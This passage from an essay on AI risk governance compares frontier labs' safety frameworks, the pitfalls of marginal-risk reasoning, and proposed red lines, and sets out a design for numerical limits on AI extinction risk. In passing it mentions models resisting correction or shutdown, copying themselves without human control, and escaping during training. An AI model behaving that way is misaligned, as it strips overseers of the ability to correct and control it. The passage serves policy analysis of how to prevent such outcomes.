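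OpenAI has since published several proposals for stricter rules. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documents before any company continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally these would be full safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes layers of protection: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and safeguards against misuse after release. These layers should reduce risk, but listing them doesn't set a limit on how much risk may remain.

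OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from November, comes closer to setting a limit. The company wants to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", but also considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI. In a policy statement, OpenAI also promised to work for international standards on "when and how development should slow or stop". A shared limit of this kind would solve the problem of competitors, but it doesn't constrain anyone until governments or companies agree on it.

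In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet the legal requirements of California and the EU. It states that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so anyone checking whether OpenAI has kept within its limits has to ask which definition the company is using.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published frameworks in 2025 that rely on tests of what models can do. The frameworks differ most in how they treat competitors and whether they use numbers.

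Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. In September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation and gave more attention to models that might resist being corrected or shut down. It releases a model that has reached a critical level only after an internal body judges the safeguards adequate. But the February 2025 version of the framework warned that whether the company adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The company reasoned that some protections do society little good unless everybody uses them. For example, protecting one company's model from theft does little good if thieves can easily steal an equally capable model from a rival.

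Meta's framework of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as a large biological attack, and works backwards to what a model would have to contribute. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" such an outcome if the company couldn't reduce the risk enough. Because of the word "uniquely", the promise wouldn't apply if criminals could already carry out the same attack with another company's model, so Meta didn't need a separate clause about competitors.

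The framework that xAI, now part of SpaceX, published in August 2025 is unusual because it sets numerical criteria. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and to lie in fewer than half the cases in an honesty test, which is a very generous allowance. Numbers make it much easier to check whether a company has kept its promise. But these are test scores, not probabilities of a catastrophe. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 14 phrasings of a dangerous question would have about a 51% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴).

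### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Meta's word "uniquely" and the clauses about competitors depend on marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline, such as the models already on the market. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single decision considered on its own. If a chemistry textbook in every library explains how to make a poison, a chatbot that repeats the recipe adds little danger, and blocking it would mostly inconvenience students. Regulators who ignored this would waste effort restricting information that anyone can find.

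Risk can build up when developers apply the test repeatedly and measure each model against the latest ones. Suppose the models now on the market carry a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a rule allows a new model as long as it raises this risk by no more than a tenth. The first release may raise the risk to 0.11%. That becomes the baseline for the next release, which may raise it to 0.121%.

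| Releases | Highest total risk if the baseline rises with each release | Highest total risk if the baseline stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 0.26% | 0.11% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 50 | 11.7% | 0.11% |

After 50 releases, the yearly risk could be more than 100 times its starting level, even if every developer followed the rule. Five companies that each released a new model every three months would reach 50 releases in two and a half years. No one would have decided that an 11.7% risk was acceptable or been required to report it.

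Assessing only marginal risk can also hide a danger. Suppose three companies' models could each help terrorists make a deadly virus, and together they create a 2% chance of a pandemic. If one company withdrew its model, the terrorists would use another, and the chance would still be 2%. Each company can therefore truthfully claim that its marginal risk is zero, yet withdrawing all three models would remove the danger. Each company's calculation assumes that the other two will keep their models available, even though they are making the same calculation.

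Anthropic's rules address part of this problem. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If the industry's total risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little, it must also describe its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, its board and the trust that elects most of its directors must approve the report. These rules make it much less likely that the total risk will grow unnoticed, but a company can still report a high total risk and then add to it.

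### What twelve company frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks that twelve AI companies had published by late 2025 with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, covering how it finds, analyses and reduces risks and how it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

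The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the practices of the highest-scoring company on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with every company's best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Companies could apparently improve their governance a great deal by copying one another. They have less to copy in risk analysis, which includes setting a risk tolerance, the maximum risk they would accept. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating their risk tolerance. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

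Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for companies to state their risk tolerance. Without a stated tolerance, a company still accepts some level of risk when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders can't see what that level is. A stated tolerance also shows when standards slip. If a company had written in 2025 that it would accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe, a later change to 1 in 1,000 would be much easier to notice than a shift towards a more permissive meaning of "acceptable".

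Several companies measured their risk against that of competitors, and the researchers warn that this could lead them to weaken their standards together. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and often didn't make clear who could make or veto the decision. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody had thought of. Their plans for a loss of human control were mostly ideas for future research. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

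The scores call for some caution because the researchers judged only whether a document contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. A careful company with a short policy would therefore score badly. The researchers also concede that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. The study predates the changes of 2026, so Anthropic's 34% was for a policy that still committed the company, in most circumstances, to pausing regardless of what competitors did.

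Some frameworks had become weaker over time, and without a record of changes outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a company was learning from experience or lowering its standards. Anthropic publishes such a record, but the judgement can still be difficult. In 2024 the company extended the time allowed between full assessments from three months to six, saying that frequent testing had left its staff too little time to test thoroughly. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer, saying that the science wasn't mature enough to support a precise figure. Both explanations are plausible, but an engineer who didn't know how strong a bridge was would normally make the safety margin larger, and the EU code also treats uncertainty as a reason for having a margin.

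Setting the acceptable level of risk before assessing a product is one of the oldest established practices in risk management, and it doesn't depend on how fast the product changes. It therefore still applies to AI, although companies could object that mature industries' methods don't suit a technology that changes every few months. Ziosi and colleagues agree that most AI risk standards were written for narrower systems, but they also find that new practices for frontier AI often conflict with established risk management and may undermine it.

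### Proposals for outright prohibition

Some campaigners and politicians think companies shouldn't set these limits at all. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with support from more than 200 prominent people, asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. Its examples include giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and allowing AI systems to copy themselves without human control. By early December 2026, governments had made no such agreement.

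One criticism of the call is that it gives examples but leaves governments to decide where the lines should be, so people who want red lines may still disagree about every one of them. The US government raised a more basic objection that same week, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected international attempts to control AI centrally.

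Red lines have the advantage that people can recognise a violation, such as an AI system copying itself onto someone else's computer, without estimating the probability of extinction. Some are also easy to obey. For example, a government can decide not to connect AI to its nuclear weapons. It is harder for a developer to guarantee that its model will never copy itself, because the developer doesn't fully control the model's behaviour. Prohibiting any chance of self-copying would block almost every advanced model, while allowing a small chance would turn the red line into a risk limit.

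Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill, which hasn't become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Because the ban depends on what a system can do, a developer couldn't escape it by promising benefits such as a cure for cancer or by pointing out that a rival had moved first, at least if the rival was also subject to US law.

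Reason, a magazine that generally opposes regulation, argued in a November article, *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that the traits listed in the bill would cover systems already in use. Bans on capabilities are often difficult to define. A broad definition prohibits useful products that are nowhere near dangerous enough to end humanity, while a narrow one may take effect only after a developer has built the dangerous system. The bill's supporters could answer that stopping too early is better than stopping too late, but that answer is weaker if the ban removes tools that millions of people rely on.

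A ban in one country also leaves developers elsewhere free to continue, the same problem that led Anthropic to make its commitments conditional. A law still reduces this problem more than a company's promise does, because it binds all American developers, so none of them falls behind the others by obeying it.

Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This ban would leave most current products alone and target the process most likely to produce superintelligence quickly. But it would have to define that process, and companies already use AI for much of their programming. Anthropic has tried to write such a definition for its own threshold on automated research. Part of it requires AI progress to double in speed. The company revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that the threshold wouldn't be met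 if AI sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it by as much. It admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

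## How to write a limit that benefits cannot move

The rules for AI described so far mostly let developers decide how much risk is too much, or ban a technology without giving a probability. A hard limit needs more detail. Whoever writes it must decide when benefits count, which harm the limit covers, what it applies to, how much room to leave for error and who may grant exceptions. If any of these is vague, a developer can argue that its product is too valuable to refuse.

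### Test the limit before weighing benefits

The simplest safeguard is to fix the order of the questions. A regulator first asks whether the risk is below the limit. If it isn't, the regulator rejects the application without considering the benefits. If it is, the regulator weighs the remaining risk against the benefits and may still reject the application.

Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. One developer has an AI that would cure cancer but carries a 1 in 2,000 risk, and another has an AI that would slightly improve spreadsheets and carries a 1 in 20,000 risk. The regulator should refuse the first because it exceeds the limit, and the second because its trivial benefit doesn't justify 400,000 expected deaths.

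The first refusal is hard to accept because a 1 in 2,000 risk means four million expected deaths, while cancer kills about ten million people every year, so a simple comparison of expected deaths favours the cure. The main reply is that a regulator will rarely face such a clear choice. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) think benefits are even harder to measure than risks. Their memo on an expert meeting at Oxford, *Risk Tiers*, gives the example of predicting whether a particular system will help cure cancer. A developer with billions at stake can always produce a larger estimate of the benefits, and a regulator will struggle to disprove it.

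The Oxford memo recommends focusing on harm until there is a better basis for comparison. But it also suggests that benefits might one day qualify a high-risk system for release, which would make its highest tier a presumption rather than a hard limit.

Benefits can still affect the choice of the figure, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung make them central to that choice. This still means weighing benefits against risks, but it happens earlier, when the people choosing the figure don't yet have a finished product to sell. To preserve this advantage, the law should allow changes to the limit only at fixed dates, such as every five years, and never while an application is pending.

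### Name the harm

If a limit covers "severe harm", people can disagree about what counts as severe. If the term included any accident with 1,000 deaths, a limit strict enough to guard against extinction would probably forbid large dams. If the limit covered only the death of every human being, it would not apply to a disaster that left a few thousand survivors. It is better to have one limit for existential catastrophe and separate, looser limits for smaller disasters.

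Experts seem to prefer separate risk thresholds for different harms to a single threshold. For the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett and his co-authors invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. They rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Separate thresholds scored 1.22 on average, while a single threshold for unacceptable risks scored −0.67.

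The limit should also cover the harm from all causes combined. AI companies usually assess biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control one at a time, and Ziosi and colleagues note that the companies often don't say how they would combine the results. Suppose a model could end humanity in four ways, each with a probability of 1 in 20 million. If each were tested separately against a limit of 1 in 20 million, the model would pass, even though its total risk would be 1 in 5 million.

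A permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future is harder to define than extinction. If AI systems made every important decision and treated people well, some people would call that a catastrophe and others a success. Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by listing examples, such as an AI that controls a country's armed forces and that nobody can switch off. A court or regulator would still have to decide borderline cases.

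### Russell's figure

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has proposed a numerical limit on the chance of extinction. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he starts with nuclear meltdowns, for which he puts the acceptable chance at one in ten million a year. He argues that the acceptable chance of extinction must therefore be between one in 100 million and one in a billion, so he considers today's AI systems "100,000 to a million times too dangerous".

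Those multiples imply a current risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. That is much lower than the 10% to 25% that some AI executives have given, but their figures aren't annual. Russell's starting point, his figure for a meltdown, is more doubtful. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, the US nuclear regulator's limit for damage to a reactor's core is 1 in 10,000 a year, 1,000 times looser than Russell's figure. Starting from that limit and making extinction 10 to 100 times rarer, as he does, would give a limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. It is also unclear why extinction should be only 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown, when it would kill everyone.

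Russell gave a better argument in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, and that people would accept closer to 1 in 100 million a year. A risk at that level would add little to the natural risks humanity has always faced. But we have tolerated asteroids mainly because we couldn't stop them, so our tolerance doesn't show that we would accept a second danger of the same size. On the other hand, people who already face larger man-made risks might reasonably accept more than 1 in 100 million a year from a technology that reduced those risks.

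Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year would mean 80 expected deaths a year. The example below uses a limit 100 times looser, one in a million a year, which would mean 8,000. Neither limit follows from a proof, and the rest of the design works the same way with either.

### Choose the unit

"One in a million" means little until we know what it applies to. Suppose it is the highest chance of existential catastrophe per year from all AI companies together, and that five developers each release four models a year. If they share the limit equally, each release may carry a risk of

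10⁻⁶ / (5 × 4) = 5 × 10⁻⁸,

or 1 in 20 million. The table shows what happens if developers read the same number differently.

| How developers apply the limit | Highest risk per release | Highest total risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| The whole industry shares it | 1 in 20 million | 1 in a million |
| Each developer applies it to its own releases for the year | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| Each developer applies it to every release | 1 in a million | 1 in 50,000 |

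In the bottom row, the total is 20 times the intended limit, even though every developer can say it obeyed the limit. The total would also grow with the industry, and could reach about 1 in 4,200 a year if 20 developers each released a model every month. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the combined risk from all the companies, while discussion tends to focus on each company's own process.

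Adding up the shares overstates the total if several models have the same flaw. It understates the total if models from different companies are dangerous only in combination and nobody assigns that danger to any of them.

The law must also set how long each share lasts, because a model may stay in use for years. If developers never withdrew any models, there could be 200 in use after ten years. At a risk of 1 in 20 million a year each, their combined risk would be 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times the limit. To prevent this, the regulator could count a model's lifetime risk in the year of its release, or make developers renew its share every year.

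The total should include training runs and internal use, because counting only public releases would miss some of the greatest dangers. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, with little outside scrutiny. A model could also escape during training, before any release.

Equal shares are simple but wasteful, since a program that reads X-rays would use almost none of its share. The regulator could auction the shares instead, as some governments do with pollution permits. Developers of the most valuable projects could then bid the most, so benefits would influence who used the allowance but not its size. However, a developer could save money by underestimating its risk, so somebody else would have to check the estimates. Auctions would also favour rich companies over new ones.

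### Leave a safety margin

If the limit per release is 1 in 20 million, a developer whose best estimate is 1 in 20 million may well be over it. Caputo and colleagues recommend a buffer based on the possible measurement error. If the true risk could be ten times the estimate, the estimate should be no higher than 1 in 200 million. If better methods reduced the possible error to a factor of two, 1 in 40 million would be enough, so developers would have a reason to improve their measurements. The Oxford memo also calls for larger buffers in higher-risk tiers and stronger evidence before anyone shrinks them.

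Safety margins can compound. If the engineers, the company's safety team and the regulator each add a factor of ten without telling one another, the limit becomes 1,000 times stricter, which no one intended. The regulator should therefore ask for best estimates and apply the margin once, at the end.

A larger problem is that no such margin covers the chance that the safety argument itself is wrong. In the example based on Ord and colleagues' formula, that chance alone raised a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in a million, enough to use up the whole industry's allowance for the year. If the industry limit were 1 in 10,000 a year, each share would be 1 in 200,000, and the same argument would pass because the risk would be about a fifth of that share.

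So in practice, the illustrative limit would pause the most capable systems until developers had much better evidence, and Russell's would pause them for longer.

### Turn the limit into something developers can test

No test can detect a 1 in 20 million chance of ending the world. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a partial solution in 2024. A company or regulator would set risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. The risk thresholds would justify the capability thresholds, which are easier to check.

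A smaller disaster shows how this might work. Suppose the limit on the chance that a model helps someone start a pandemic is 1 in 10,000 a year. Analysts expect one group to try every ten years, and they expect the model's safeguards to stop nine groups out of ten from getting help. If *s* is the chance that a group with the model's help succeeds, then

0.1 × 0.1 × *s* ≤ 0.0001,

so *s* can be no higher than 1%. The capability threshold is the test result at which experts think a model would give a group that much chance of success.

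If terrorist attempts became ten times more common, the highest acceptable *s* would fall to 0.1%, even if the model hadn't changed. The same would happen if a flaw in the safeguards let every group through. A capability threshold that isn't based on a risk threshold gives no indication of when it needs to change.

The calculation depends on its inputs, so a developer could get a more generous threshold by assuming that few people will try to misuse its model. But if the developer has to publish the calculation, critics can see which number they disagree with. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds are hard to evaluate reliably, and think those thresholds should have a more direct role if estimates improve.

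Participants in the 2024 survey modestly supported basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, which scored 0.54 overall. Private-sector respondents were neutral (−0.08), while the others averaged 0.70. Participants also supported setting a threshold above which risks are unacceptable (1.25), but they were neutral on a strict rule against deploying any system that exceeds a risk threshold (0), mainly because they considered current risk estimates unreliable. They preferred that companies examine such a system further before deploying it (1.49).

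Their worry is reasonable, since a strict rule based on a bad estimate may block a safe product or allow a dangerous one. But further examination has to end in a decision about whether to go ahead, and if the evidence is still poor at that point, a hard limit means the developer may not proceed.

### Decide who may grant exceptions

An exception can turn a hard limit into a presumption, as HSE's phrase "exceptional reasons" shows. An exception to a limit on extinction risk fits the limit's purpose only if the project lowers the total risk of extinction. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar principle from established risk management, called "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk may be acceptable if an equal or greater reduction elsewhere offsets it. For example, an AI that adds a 1 in 100,000 risk of extinction might qualify if it removed a 1 in 20,000 risk of a pandemic that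 would kill everyone.

Developers could exploit even this narrow exception. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that carefully built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. He may be right, but suppose two companies each create a 1% risk of extinction and each claims to halve the risk from the other. Together they would still leave a risk of about 1%, and there would be none if neither had gone ahead. The exception should therefore count only reductions in dangers that the limit can't control, such as natural pandemics or AI projects in countries that haven't adopted it.

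A panel of judges and technical experts with no stake in the industry could decide whether a case qualifies for an exception, publish its reasons and grant the exception for a limited time. The decision shouldn't be made by the developer or by a minister who has promised voters that AI will bring growth. The panel might be too slow in a real emergency, so a government might want the power to act first. If so, the law should require the panel to confirm or cancel the government's decision within days, although that would be little help if the catastrophe had already happened.

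### Who should set the limit

A company knows more about its models than anyone else, but it makes more money if the limit is loose. Participants in the 2024 survey strongly agreed that conflicts of interest could influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies might play down risks to stay below them (1.44). The statement that companies alone should set thresholds received the lowest score of all 98.

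| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies now, but governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

A panel can represent many interests, but it can't fine anyone or stop a training run. The same experts wanted thresholds that governments could enforce (1.46).

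Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to show that they meet it. The agencies weigh the technology's advantages when they choose the level. Regulators have the necessary expertise, but they often depend on the industry for information, and they were not elected to decide what chance of extinction the public should face.

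A legislature has a better claim to make that choice, but it may be too slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Legislatures also tend to act after disasters, whereas a limit on extinction risk has to be set beforehand. Behrens and Özcan recall that the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after several had failed.

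An international body could represent more of the people at risk, since no country's parliament answers to the whole world. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a mixed precedent. It sets standards and inspects sites, but many of its standards aren't binding and it leaves specific limits to each country. France's limit for reactor failure is ten times stricter than America's. Such differences may be tolerable for reactors, but if two countries set different limits on the risk of extinction, everybody is exposed to the risk that the looser limit allows.

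It probably makes the most sense for legislatures to set the overall figure, regulators to divide it and check the evidence, and a treaty to extend it to other countries. Koessler and colleagues likewise think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to define risk thresholds, and the Oxford memo leaves the choice to governments and public deliberation.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

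In November 2026 Amodei proposed a US law that would require developers to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and let independent evaluators work inside their companies. The government would be able to block training that was too risky. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The power to block training is the part of the plan closest to a hard limit, and it would apply before a dangerous model existed. But the government would need a standard for using it. Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but a hard limit would require a figure. Without one, a company could argue each time that its next model was too useful to block. A fixed wait is easier to enforce, but it doesn't make a model safe unless someone uses the time to find and correct its faults.

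Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The concern is legitimate, because a company worth trillions can afford audits and evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. A shared risk limit has the same weakness, because if five established developers held all the shares, nobody else could enter the market. Legislators could reserve some shares for new companies and make the established ones bid again every year.

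Sacks had also attacked an earlier version of the proposal. In September, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported his argument that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. According to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he thinks safety is the developers' job and said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic". He is right that any company can slow down by itself, but that doesn't make its competitors do the same. His two complaints are also hard to reconcile, because if we can't trust AI companies to help write a law, we have even less reason to let them set their own limits.

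In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is just as suspicious of Amodei but wants the industry to have less power. He agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares based on a potential market of $30 trillion. He objects to who writes the rules, so his argument doesn't count against a limit that legislators set without giving the companies the final say.

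Congress may not act soon. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to respond. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. But Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter *AI* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which could change the prospects for a law.

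### When a limit could make things worse

A hard limit might increase the total risk if careful developers obey it and careless ones don't. Suppose two developers are racing to build superintelligence, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first system matters. The careful developer's system would have a 2% chance of causing extinction, and the careless developer's would have a 10% chance.

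| Limit | What happens | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, for both | Both continue | 6% |
| 1%, for the careful developer only | The careless developer wins | 10% |
| 1%, for both | Both wait until the risk is low enough | At most 1% |

The objection is correct about the middle row, where a limit that stops only the careful developer raises the risk from 6% to 10%. But the example supports a common limit much more strongly than a loose one, because the loose limit in the top row still leaves a 6% risk. People in such a race may welcome a common limit. Russell testified that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shared his worry that developers were in a race they couldn't leave. In Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, Russell calls on governments to pull the brakes.

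The danger of stopping alone may be lower than even the middle row shows. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company speeds up the whole field. If the careless developer took more time without a competitor, and its risk fell to 5% as a result, the careful developer would reduce the total risk by withdrawing.

The reply fails if countries cannot establish a common limit. A government that can bind its own companies but not a foreign rival may have to choose between the top two rows. It could pass a limit that takes effect only when certain other countries adopt it, but then each country has an excuse to wait for the others. Amodei wants the United States to seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls, which might slow a rival that refuses to cooperate. If neither approach works and the careless developer is about to finish, a strict limit on the careful one could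 make extinction more likely. Supporters of the limit would then have to abandon it or admit that they have a reason for it besides preventing extinction.

A common limit also doesn't help if the delay itself is dangerous. Suppose an AI would remove every other threat to humanity's survival, and those threats carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction per year. The AI itself carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, and the limit is 1 in a million. Waiting until the AI meets the limit would reduce its risk by 0.0099 percentage points, but the other threats add that much risk in about 36 days. Any longer delay makes extinction more likely, even if every developer obeys the limit. The exception for projects that reduce total risk would cover this case only if the developer could prove that its AI would remove the other threats.

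If the other threats were no greater than Russell's 1 in 100 million a year, the same reduction would justify waiting 9,900 years. The strictest sensible limit therefore depends on how dangerous the world would be without advanced AI and how much of that danger AI could remove.
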